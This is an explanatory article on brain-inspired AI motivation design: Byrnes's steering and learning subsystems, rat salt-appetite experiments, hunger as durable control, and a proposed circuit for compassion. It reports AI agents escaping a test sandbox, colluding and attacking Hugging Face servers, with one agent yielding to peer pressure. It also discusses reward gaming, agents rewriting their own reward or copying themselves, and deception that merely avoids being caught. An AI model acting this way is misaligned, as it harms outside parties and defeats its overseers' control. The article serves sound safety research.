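# Brain-inspired reward and architecture designs for AI motivation

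## Rewards, learned values and the older parts of the brain

Brain-inspired motivation design is an area of AI safety research that draws on the human brain for ways to give AI systems stable and benign motives. People don't have to be taught to feel hunger, pain, fear or a desire for company. Over a lifetime, these feelings shape what people come to want, including things that no gene could specify, such as a particular career or a particular friend's good opinion. Most people also come to care, within limits, about the welfare of others. Researchers ask whether an AI could have something like the drives behind that care, and whether it would keep caring as it became more capable.

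Much of the work comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety. He focuses on brain-like AGI, his name for a hypothetical general AI that learns and plans by methods similar to the brain's. He and most others in the area use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

### Reward and learned value

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a numerical score for what it does or what happens to it. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the example of a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press can count as +1. Nobody tells the robot which movements to make. It tries things, and the actions that tended to lead to a press become more likely.

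The reward function is usually only a few lines of code, but it strongly affects what a system learns to do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a board-game program that learns from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swaps the two signs, the same learning code produces a player that gets steadily better at losing.

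Rewards often come late. The robot has to find a can, grip it and carry it across the room before anyone presses anything, so it needs some estimate along the way of how much reward lies ahead. That estimate is the learned value function. One standard method of building it, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate for each situation in the light of what came next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

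Here s is the present situation and s′ the next one, r is any reward that arrives between them, γ is a discount that makes later reward count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and only two situations matter: can on the floor, and can in the gripper. On the first successful run, the press raises the estimate for "in the gripper" to 0.5. The estimate for "on the floor" stays at zero because the estimate for "in the gripper" was still zero when the robot made the correction. On the second run, the estimates rise to 0.75 and 0.225. With enough repetition, they settle near 1 and 0.9. The robot now values having a can in its gripper, although nobody pressed the button for gripping.

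If the robot also has a model of the house, it can imagine a course of action before taking it. When it considers going to the kitchen to look for more cans, it gets no press for the imagined trip, so it scores the plan with its learned value function and compares that score with those of other plans. After the robot acts, the reward corrects its values for next time. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, bases his account of such agents on this distinction between values, which are used to judge plans, and reward, which is used to correct the values. The values track the reward well in situations where the robot has had practice, but they are extrapolations in other situations.

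Turner goes further and argues that the robot would have no particular reason to press the button even if it could reach it and knew that pressing it would change its future behaviour. Training strengthened its routines for spotting and carrying rubbish, not a desire for button presses. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away can also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons, and that the rubbish would then stay where it is.

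How widely this applies is disputed. Turner later restricted the essay's claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan. The writer Gwern objected that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward, and the exchange prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*. Further learning may also bear out Gwern's concern, because every correction moves the agent's values closer to the reward function. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) warns that the values can match it too closely, so that the agent comes to want whatever the function rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. It is safe to say that a planning agent of this kind chooses by its learned values, but whether those values stay different from the reward depends on what the agent tries and how long it keeps learning.

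### The person who refuses the drug

People's learned values can conflict with their reward function. Someone who knows that a drug is highly addictive will often decline the first dose. In Byrnes's terms, the reward function favours taking the drug, but the learned value function weighs against it and determines the choice. A person with an opioid addiction may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, and an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking sickening. Byrnes describes this as people in effect editing their own reward function until it matches their values.

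That description can be challenged. A value function estimates long-run reward, and a person who foresees withdrawal and the loss of job and friends may be correctly predicting that the drug would bring less reward overall. On that reading, several drives have outweighed one, and the person's values are not in error. Self-control can also be analysed in terms other than reward against value. *When will's wont wants wanting* (Dayan, 2021) approaches conflicts between temptation and long-term goals through several distinctions, including liking versus wanting and online versus offline planning. The example still supports the narrower point that a strong reward within easy reach does not by itself determine what a person chooses. Turner uses cocaine to explain why. Certain algorithms have been proven to arrive at reward-maximising behaviour, but the proofs require conditions that amount to letting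 the value of every possible outcome, however remote, influence present decisions. If people met those conditions, they would cross the world to get the drug. No real learner explores that thoroughly, and trying every action at least once would soon kill it.

An engineer who had written the human reward function to keep bodies fed, safe and fertile would have a problem with both the drug user and the abstainer. The user gets reward without doing anything it was meant to encourage. This is specification gaming, which means earning reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The abstainer acts on motives that developed under the reward function and now oppose it. This is goal misgeneralization, which means learning motives that fit the reward in training but no longer fit it in new situations. Most readers will side with the abstainer, as Byrnes expects. An agent's departures from its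 reward look sensible to the agent, but much less so to a programmer who has to predict what an agent will do once it starts editing its own reward function.

The robot can fail in both ways. If it drops a clean cup in the bin and the person mistakes the cup for rubbish and presses the button, the robot has gamed the specification. In Byrnes's more serious example, a programmer may intend to penalize lying, but the penalty can arrive only when someone notices the lie, so in practice it penalizes getting caught. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a less obvious source of error. People tend to write their beliefs about how to reach a goal into the reward, as if the means were part of the goal. For example, someone who wants a clean house might reward the robot for filling the bin.

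Goal misgeneralization could occur if, for example, all the rubbish in the robot's training was red cans. The robot comes to value red things in bins, and in a new house it carries off a child's red shoe. Nobody presses the reward button, so the value it assigns to this drops, and after a few shoes it stops making the mistake. An agent that keeps learning will correct many of its mistakes this way. Byrnes worries about plans that cannot be undone after being carried out even once, such as copying itself to another computer or rewriting the reward function, because the correction would come too late.

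### What the parts of the brain do

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns patterns in sensory input and uses them to build a model of the world, which people use to think and plan. The striatum lies deeper and learns to predict how well a thought or an action will turn out. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors the body's needs and helps produce hunger, thirst, mating and parenting. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord, runs reflexes and vital functions, and has some crude senses of its own. In mice, one brainstem circuit detects a dark shape growing overhead, like a diving bird, and directly triggers escape.

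In this picture, the robot's model of the house corresponds roughly to the cortex, its value estimates to the striatum, and the person with the button to the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his chapter *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes groups the cortex and striatum with other learning areas as the Learning Subsystem. He groups the hypothalamus and brainstem as the Steering Subsystem, where he places the innate drives.

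People often call the second group the "old" brain. The habit goes back to the triune brain theory of the 1960s and 1970s, which held that evolution added a mammalian layer and then a human one on top of a reptile's brain. Byrnes rejects the theory because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers. He still divides the brain, but by whether each part has to learn what it does. He holds that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume starts out without knowledge and acquires it within a lifetime.

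Not everyone accepts this view of the cortex. Byrnes's 2026 announcement, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who agree with it. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, disagree and think that the cortex comes with specialised modules already in place. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay sympathetic to the theory, calls it far from validated in its details but cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues as support. They found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the complicated machinery should be if drives are hardwired. But variety of cells is weak evidence about function, and the finding does not show that those cells train the cortex.

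Whether the brain does reinforcement learning is contested, and the answer depends largely on how broadly one defines the term. Few would object if it covers any creature that repeats what has gone well, but the brain does not run the algorithms currently in use. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, list the origin of the reward function in animals among the approach's open problems. In his chapter *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes presents his model as his own belief rather than a consensus, which he thinks neuroscience never has.

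### Two things to copy

Asterisk divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two while neglecting the third. The division matters to designers who want to borrow from the brain, because "brain-inspired" proposals may differ in which of the three they borrow.

One brain-inspired design choice is the content of the drives. A designer might write a reward function, modeled on human sympathy, that rewards the agent when the agent believes a person is well. This is a reward design, and it could be used in almost any reinforcement learner. A household robot would keep its present hardware and software and receive a different reward signal.

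The other is the architecture, in which a fixed part both trains and constrains a learning part. The robot would get a separate module that has its own camera and that the learner could not rewrite. This module would issue the score and would stop the arm whenever a hand came near the gripper, whatever value the learner assigned to the next can.

A brain-like arrangement does not guarantee kindness, and an AI could be kind without one. Byrnes imagines an AI with this arrangement and a built-in drive to increase a bank balance. He thinks it would work for a while, until the AI became competent enough to think of borrowing money or hacking the bank. Jeff Hawkins, who also advocates the two-part picture, has argued that a copy of the cortex would have no goals and so pose no danger. Byrnes similarly replies that a working AI would have drives attached to that cortex, and its safety would depend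 on which ones. Another weakness of the arrangement is that hardwired drives can still be changed. Ordinary thought can't reach the circuits behind human drives, but people who dislike what those circuits reward have found pills, such as naltrexone, that change it.

Byrnes expects that, by default, developers will build in whatever drives an AI needs to learn at all, perhaps curiosity, and add a commercial target that is easy to measure. He expects them to leave out compassion and guilt, because nobody knows how the brain produces them and an AI can be capable without them. As evidence that it can, he points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, do science and answer questions about ethics correctly without feeling moved by the answers. Part of this evidence comes from people he knows personally, so it is only suggestive, but the reasoning behind the claim is easier to check. An onlooker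 who sees a man queue for ice cream learns what the man wants and what he gets, but that knowledge doesn't make the onlooker want him to have it. Similarly, an agent without social drives could understand people extremely well and use that understanding for whatever goals it already had.

### The argument from human kindness

Researchers in this field are hopeful because a motivation system that produces kindness in a capable agent seems to exist already, in humans. Some people are reliably kind, even when nobody is watching or when unkindness would benefit them. Their kindness comes from a brain in which, on the account above, innate drives train a learner. Engineers who understood that system might be able to build another. Byrnes says that human social instincts seem to be an "existence proof" for reward functions that do not make an agent ruthless.

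Byrnes's argument depends heavily on the claim that kindness comes from innate drives, because a designer could not copy kindness through a reward function if people reached it by reason alone. In support of the claim, he argues that the game-playing program MuZero, with its reward fixed at zero, would make random moves forever and never start to pursue justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociality, and others that orchestrate aggression, and he expects the same of humans. Finally, he agrees with David Hume that facts about the world cannot establish what one ought to do without some further motive.

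The argument applies most directly to agents that get their abilities from reinforcement learning. A language model first learns to continue text that people wrote, and Byrnes grants that it can pick up decent behaviour from that text. An agent that learns from its own trial and error has no such text to learn from. Byrnes thinks the same worry applies more to a language model as more of its competence comes from reinforcement learning.

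His most recent version is more cautious. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, the outlook is bleak whatever anyone builds. He does not want to copy human drives exactly, partly because he would rather leave out bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst. The same drives might also have different results in an AGI, which would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed.

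## Hunger and salt appetite as models of durable control

Neuroscientists know much more about how the brain produces hunger than about how it produces kindness, so hunger is a good test case for the idea that a few built-in drives can durably control a much larger learning system. In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), Anthony Zador, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, proposes that AI safety researchers learn from biological brains, where a small set of wants has this kind of control. Large language models learn mostly from huge volumes of text, and a final round of training then rewards helpful and harmless behaviour. Zador compares the result of that final round to a veneer that comes off easily.

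### Knowing and caring

Zador begins with an attack by AI agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test, each in a supposedly sealed environment. They got out and began to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked for the attack, which went on for days. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

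One agent objected before running its code on the company's servers, writing that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but gave in when another agent pressed it to continue. A few agents quit the attack, and hardly any tried to warn a person. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules and did not care. He uses "know" to mean that a system contains some representation of the fact that an action is harmful, and "care" to mean that this fact changes what the system does.

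These definitions let him avoid the question of whether the agents have feelings. This is useful because descriptions of the incident in human terms have drawn criticism. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but objected to the language of a viral post about "secret AI civilizations".

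Zador's definition of caring is too broad. It includes a poisoner who looks up which mushrooms are deadly, since he also changes what he does because of a fact about harm. To count as caring, the fact has to weigh against the action, and weigh heavily enough. The agent that wrote the objection hesitated, and a few others left, so their knowledge had some effect, but in most cases the effect was too weak to stop them. A safety engineer would want the weight to be large and to stay that way when another agent argues against it. Hunger is a promising model because nobody can argue a starving person out of wanting food.

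### How a hardwired circuit can respond to soup

The circuits behind hunger lie mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, he compares their rules to what programmers call business logic, code that handles specific requirements one by one, such as which form to attach to a Texas tax return. For an undernourished animal, the rule might be to produce a feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth, and dull pain.

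People, however, get their food through supermarkets, menus and other things that the genome can't encode. Concepts like these are in the cortex, part of the Learning Subsystem. The genome can't specify a rule for the neurons that represent "soy sauce", because nothing determines in advance which neurons those will be.

The Steering Subsystem's own senses solve part of the problem. Taste signals go to the cortex and also to a nucleus in the medulla, in the lower brainstem, so a hardwired circuit can respond to salt or sugar on the tongue. But these signals carry no information about what is in the fridge. For that, Byrnes proposes thought assessors, learned predictors that he places mainly in the extended striatum, a group of areas that includes the striatum and part of the amygdala. Each assessor receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict one thing that the Steering Subsystem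 is about to do, such as trigger salivation. There may be hundreds or thousands of them.

Suppose a hungry child tries miso soup for the first time. In Byrnes's model, the loop runs as follows:

1. A thought arises in the cortex, roughly "I'm going to eat this soup".
2. The thought assessors respond to it. One of them estimates how good the thought is overall, and corresponds to the learned value function. Others predict particular bodily reactions, such as salivation or nausea. Because the soup is new, all these predictions are weak.
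3. The Steering Subsystem combines the predictions with the state of the body and issues reward or punishment for the thought. It can adopt the assessor's overall estimate or override it. If the result is positive, the child lifts the spoon. If it is negative, she thinks of something else.
4. The soup reaches her tongue, and the brainstem detects salt and triggers salivation. The salivation assessor had not predicted this, so the actual reaction serves as a correction. Inputs from the cortex that would have helped the prediction become stronger, and irrelevant ones become weaker.

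The next day, just thinking of soup leads the assessor to predict salivation. If the child is hungry, the Steering Subsystem rewards the thought and she asks for a bowl. If she has a stomach bug, the same prediction leads it to punish the thought. The hardwired circuit responds to the predicted salivation and has no concept of soup. The learning system has learned which thoughts should produce that prediction.

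### The Dead Sea salt experiment

An experiment on rats tests the third step, in which the body's state determines whether a predicted outcome is good or bad. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational 'Wanting'*, put twelve rats in a chamber where metal levers sometimes came out of the walls, each with its own sound. Pressing a lever had no effect. One lever signalled that a tube in the rat's mouth was about to deliver a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The researchers needed the tube because rats don't usually drink anything that salty. Another lever signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing.

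After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the brain signals of severe salt deficiency, a condition these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again without any solution.

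Within seconds of the salt lever's first appearance that day, the rats were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Until then, they had always found the strong salt solution disgusting. They were about as drawn to the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them excitable. When the researchers gave them the salt solution later that day, the rats stuck out their tongues and licked their paws, as rats do for sugar, about 40 times as often as on earlier days. Several days later, after their salt levels had recovered, they lost much of their interest in the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

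The sample was only twelve rats, but the effect was large and appeared in essentially all of them. Other laboratories had seen something similar. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments in which rats had learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. Once deprived of salt, the rats sought out that taste, although they had never tasted salt while deprived.

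Robinson and Berridge present their result as evidence against the dominant account of reward learning in neuroscience, on which a cue is attractive today because of the rewards that followed it in the past. Under the temporal-difference rule, a rat's estimate for the salt lever should have stayed negative until the rat tasted salt again and liked it. Showing the lever without any solution could at most have moved the estimate up towards zero. The formula they prefer, from Zhang and colleagues, adds the present state of the body to the learned value. In simplified form:

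Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γ V(s′)

Here Ṽ(s) is how attractive the cue is now, r is the value learned from past outcomes, κ represents the body's current state, and γ V(s′) is the discounted value of what comes next. If r is −1, nothing of value follows and κ is 1, then log κ is zero, so the lever has a value of −1 and the rat avoids it. If the need for salt raises κ to 10, the natural logarithm is about 2.3, and the value rises to +1.3 without any new learning.

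The formula describes the flip, but it doesn't explain why only the salt lever flipped. If κ rose for every cue, the third lever would have become attractive too, so something must link the need for salt to salt cues in particular. Robinson and Berridge suggest that this link is a sensory memory. The lever brings the salty taste to mind, and the brain values that taste anew according to its current need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models the same interaction between need and taste by calculating reward from the body's distance from balance.

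Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, uses his loop to explain the result. On his account, the thought assessors predict that salt is about to arrive both before and after the injection. A hardwired rule in the Steering Subsystem turns that prediction into punishment when the rat has plenty of salt and into reward when it has too little. Salt deficiency can kill, so it makes sense for the genome to supply the rule rather than leave it to trial and error. In this model, a salt-deprived rat gets something like a reward-button press for salt it only expects, whereas a robot whose trainer rewards it by pressing a button gets no press for a trip to the kitchen that it only imagines.

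The disagreement with reinforcement learning is therefore narrower than it first appears. Robinson and Berridge reject the claim that past rewards alone determine what an animal wants, which Byrnes doesn't claim either. He keeps a reward function and a learned value function, and adds a way for the fixed part to respond to an expected outcome before it happens. This design would be attractive for an AI because its designers could reverse what it wanted by changing the state of the fixed part, without retraining the learner.

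### How far the control reaches

Another well-known experiment seems to contradict the salt result. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats thirsty but no longer hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. These rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training, strongly preferred the lever. It seems the rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

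Byrnes thinks the main difference is how soon and how directly the drink followed the lever. In the salt experiment, the solution arrived the moment the lever went back into the wall. In the other experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a compartment and open a flap before it could drink. He suggests that delay and extra steps quickly weaken predictions of bodily reactions, but weaken the prediction of overall value much less. He estimates that in rodents the overall prediction takes up perhaps a fifth of the extended striatum, compared with a tiny fraction of one per cent for each bodily prediction. But the overall prediction depends on experience, so it can't guide a rat in a bodily state the rat has never been in.

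An accident in Balleine's first study supports this. Rats that had always been hungry in training kept eagerly pressing the food lever when they were full, but then often failed to open the flap to get the food. Pressing the lever still depended on the food's old value, while opening the flap, the step closest to the food, depended on their current lack of appetite. Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine that evening and vomited. The next morning he happily went looking for more watermelon, and felt sick only when he got close to the stalls.

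A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague shows that when what an animal needs is out of reach, a drive can make the animal more active without directing it to the right action. Rats lived with two doors, one leading to salt water and one to plain water. For some rats, a lever opened the salt door, and the water door opened by itself from time to time. For the others, the lever opened the water door, and the salt door opened by itself. When the researchers made all the rats salt-deprived and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often, although it had never brought salt to half of them. Byrnes's explanation is that just being in the cage made the rats expect salt, and the resulting reward encouraged whatever they thought of doing.

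Byrnes allows that his explanation of the salt result may be wrong. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times earlier in life, while eating feed that tasted faintly salty, and their learned values may have generalized from that. Earlier learning may also have affected a version of the thirst experiment. When other researchers repeated it with weaker sugar water, the rats preferred the lever straight away, perhaps because the drink tasted like the plain water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives. In January 2026, Byrnes added that some bodily predictions in humans seem to reach further than the watermelon story suggests. His first attempt to draw lessons from the salt experiment, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), now carries a notice that it contains many mistakes and confusions. He considers such experiments a rather poor guide to how brains work, because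 different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

Salt may also be an unusual case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) confirms that dopamine neurons in rats respond to a salty solution in opposite ways depending on the animal's salt level, but the researchers knew of no other food that can switch from punishment to reward. Hunger and cold only make food and warmth more attractive.

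The brain mechanisms that produce wanting can also direct it at the wrong object. In *Wanting what hurts* (2025), researchers stimulated neurons in the amygdala while rats were near a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats began to seek out the rod and repeatedly climbed over a barrier to reach it. The shocks may have been just as unpleasant as before. Any AI with a similar control signal would need protection against anything that could trigger the signal at the wrong time, including the AI itself.

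### The evidence from cell types

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) expands on the cell-type evidence for Byrnes's theory from Chen's 2023 study of mice. It draws on atlases of the whole mouse brain, which researchers made by measuring gene activity in millions of individual cells, sorting the cells into types and mapping where each type occurs. The atlases confirm that the brainstem, hypothalamus and other deep areas have the greatest variety of cell types. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but these are largely copies of the same few types. Many neuroscientists had expected to find the most types in the cortex, and one, Richard Masland, estimated that it might have as many as 1,000.

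In the learning areas, the number of neurons can rise by orders of magnitude while the number of neuron types stays almost constant, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding more of the same units. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the number of types climbs quickly along with the number of neurons. Chen and Macosko use swallowing to illustrate why. Swallowing involves dozens of muscles in a precise order and has to fit in with breathing so that food stays out of the airway. An animal that had to learn this by trial and error could choke to death.

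Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory, reads the atlas data as a sign that the brain contains both a learner and a teacher. The learner needs only a generic scaffold and a learning algorithm, but evolution has to build into the teacher detailed information about the situations its species is likely to face.

Swallowing also shows the weakness of this reading, because a brain with no internal teacher would still need special circuits to swallow, breathe and vomit, and these might account for much of the variety. Chen and Macosko's paper is not independent support for the theory, since they took the idea of the two subsystems from Byrnes and thank him for his help.

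Experiments that switch cells on directly are more informative. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea, a feeling of suffocation and something like the experience of social isolation. Marblestone adds evidence from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. This arrangement suits many separate teaching signals better than a single score. The evidence supports the general idea of thought assessors, although Marblestone acknowledges that the details of Byrnes's anatomy and algorithms still need working out.

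### Old brains, new brains and changing drives

Byrnes concedes that his picture still resembles the discredited triune brain, but it groups brain regions differently. Paul MacLean, who devised the triune theory, put the basal ganglia in the "reptilian" layer with the brainstem, and the hypothalamus in a middle layer with the hippocampus and amygdala. Byrnes assigns the hippocampus, the amygdala and most of the basal ganglia to the Learning Subsystem, and the hypothalamus to the Steering Subsystem. He also thinks this division is older than the vertebrates. Even fruit flies have a learning centre, and their smell signals go both to it and to a separate area, as his theory would predict.

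For AI, the most important difference is where good motives come from. The triune picture encourages people to blame their base urges on the lower layers and credit their ideals to the cortex. Byrnes thinks every motive ultimately depends on the Steering Subsystem, including the wish to unravel the secrets of the universe. Chen and Macosko likewise place compassion and curiosity there. The usual criticisms of the triune brain concern its anatomy and evolutionary history, so they don't settle whether this account of motives is right.

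Another objection is that the supposedly fixed part changes. Chen and Macosko describe changes in the hypothalamus at puberty, and with body fat and social dominance, that alter the relative strength of an animal's drives. They compare these changes to updating a variable in a program, and contrast them with the open-ended learning in the cortex. This is a reasonable defence of the division as a description of the brain, but the division is less reassuring as a model for AI safety. A drive that grows stronger or weaker after certain experiences may be easy to describe but still dangerous if an agent can arrange to have those experiences. An engineer could leave out this kind of change, but would then need to know which of the brain's adjustments help keep its drives in balance.

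### How durable hunger is

Hunger has kept its influence while the learning part of the brain expanded. Byrnes reports that the telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 22 per cent of brain volume in frogs, 45 per cent in crocodiles, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 87 per cent in humans. All of these animals look for food when they need it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes a small set of drives could govern a more capable learner. However, evolution had hundreds of millions of years to adjust the drives as the learner grew, and animals whose drives failed left fewer descendants. An AI developer might enlarge the learner in a few months, without natural selection to test whether the drives still work.

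Hunger is very good at making people want food, but less good at keeping them well nourished. Chen and Macosko note that people with a built-in taste for calorie-rich food now live among processed sugar, which satisfies the taste without serving its original purpose. They compare this to a program that was meant to win a boat race but instead drove in circles collecting power-ups, because that scored more points. Hunger doesn't fully control behaviour either. Hunger strikers have starved to death for a political cause, and many people now take drugs that reduce their appetite. A capable learner can thus keep feeling a drive but refuse to act on it, or find a way to weaken it. Both possibilities would alarm an AI designer if the drive were concern for people.

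### From hunger to social motives

Some social drives seem to work like hunger. Marblestone cites research from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead mice to interact more when they are reunited. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found others that help to control mating. The hypothalamus therefore helps to regulate social behavior as well as food, water and temperature. But a lonely mouse seeks company to meet its own need, and it could do so without caring whether its companion was well, just as a hungry animal can seek food without caring about the welfare of what it eats.

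Concern for others is also harder to build because information about how they feel is harder to get. When a rat expects salt, the taste confirms or corrects the prediction within seconds. No organ detects whether a friend is happy. People infer it from faces, words and what they know about the friend's life, and that inference depends on concepts in the cortex. Marblestone gives the example of a researcher who makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feels ashamed. His brainstem has no concept of a scientist, and no taste or smell marks the mistake as shameful. A thought assessor could in principle connect the situation to shame, but only if some simpler innate signal had first trained it.

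Laughter is a partial model of how this might happen. Byrnes suggests that the hypothalamus contains a circuit that triggers laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, and researchers have found relevant circuits in tickled rats. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo. Later, a thought assessor could learn to respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, until the child laughs at jokes. An innate social reaction could plausibly spread to new situations this way, but laughter still begins with something the body can sense. The brain circuit Byrnes has proposed for compassion and spite would need a similar starting point.

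Social drives also vary more from person to person than hunger does. Byrnes mentions high-functioning sociopaths and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and almost no negative social emotions. A serious failure of hunger would soon show up as weight loss, but a person or an AI without compassion could hide the lack of it for years.

A social drive might have the same limited reach as the salt drive, reacting strongly to what is about to happen nearby and only weakly to consequences several steps away. An AI with such a drive might be gentle in conversation but careless about harm it causes through remote servers. The harm in the Hugging Face attack was remote in this way, since an agent that runs code on a stranger's server doesn't see anyone get hurt. The AI's learned values would have to extend its concern to distant cases, and Dickinson and Balleine's thirsty rats made that kind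 of extension only after they had experienced the outcome themselves.

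## Byrnes's proposed brain circuit for compassion and spite

Byrnes took up neuroscience largely to learn how the brain could reward people for caring about each other when no sense organ detects what a friend feels. He published an answer in 2024 and has revised it several times since. In the current version, the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he proposes a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that produces compassion towards friends, spite towards enemies and much of people's concern for their reputation.

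### The symbol-grounding problem

The symbol-grounding problem, as Byrnes uses the term, is how learned symbols come to trigger the appropriate innate reactions. For example, a woman may learn that her friend is sad from a sob, a cancelled dinner or an unusually short text message. In each case, the knowledge is a pattern of activity in her cortex, and on Byrnes's theory that pattern developed during her lifetime. He compares the contents of the cortex to a vast table of unlabelled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", yet a hardwired circuit has to respond to the right ones.

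His chapter *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in March 2025) argues that neither the genome nor learning alone can explain why a particular remark hurts someone's feelings. Suppose an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies her listener is stupid. The genome can't connect the neurons that represent this remark to a circuit for hurt feelings, for the same reason that it can't specify a rule for soy sauce. The listener's brain could learn the connection, but a learning algorithm needs a correct answer to compare its guesses with, and the source of that answer still has to be explained.

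Byrnes grants that a critic could take the puzzle as a reason to reject his view that the cortex starts without knowledge. Alternatively, the genome might encode reactions to outward signs of feeling, such as smiles. He doubts this is the main explanation, since blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. But blind people hear laughter and sobbing, so his argument is weaker evidence against built-in reactions to voices than to faces. Even if people have a built-in reaction to sobbing, something must still explain how text messages come to trigger it.

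Newly hatched geese face an easier version of the problem. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and follows it from then on. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly mother-like, including boots and boxes, and trains a learned predictor, which he calls a thought assessor, on whatever is in view. After those few hours, the learning stops permanently. The assessor now picks out one particular object, and its output goes to a hardwired circuit that can reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes considers this plausible but hasn't studied the research on imprinting in depth. His proposal for human feelings also lets a predictor learn only when the right answer is available.

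### The four ingredients

The first ingredient is a set of innate detectors. The brainstem and hypothalamus run simple calculations on sights, sounds and smells, and some of these respond to other members of the species. In humans they would include detectors for faces, voices and a human way of walking. They are crude, and Byrnes compares what the visual ones detect to patterns of blobs and motion. He proposes that they all set off one fast, involuntary response, which he calls the social attention reflex. (Until April 2026 he called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of the same species.)

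The next part of the circuit is the thought assessors, which extend innate reactions to things the detectors can't sense. They learn which thoughts tend to accompany the reflex, so the reflex can also fire when someone merely thinks of another person.

The third ingredient is control over attention and learning. When a person notices a spider, a reflex turns her eyes towards it and pulls her thoughts away from a daydream. An itch similarly draws her attention to her body. Byrnes proposes that some thought assessors learn only while a person is attending to her own bodily feelings. When she stubs her toe, the concept of pain is active in her cortex while her Steering Subsystem is producing an actual pain signal, and the assessor learns to link the two. When she reads a novel whose hero is in a rage, the concept of rage is active but she is at most mildly annoyed herself. Learning at such moments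 would make the assessor link the wrong things, so its learning rate drops to zero, although it still produces an output. Byrnes calls such an assessor an "interoceptive concept finder", interoception being the sense of one's own body. He likens it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find where it represents a concept.

The last ingredient uses the concept finder to read someone else's feelings. When the social attention reflex fires, it briefly cuts off attention to one's own body. Concepts of feelings then no longer have to match the state of one's own body, so the ones that become active are those that fit the rest of the current thought, which is about the other person. If that person seems miserable, the concept of misery becomes active and the concept finder responds to it. A gate lets this output through to the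 hardwired circuit only during the reflex. The circuit thus receives a signal that someone else seems miserable, without any built-in knowledge of faces or text messages.

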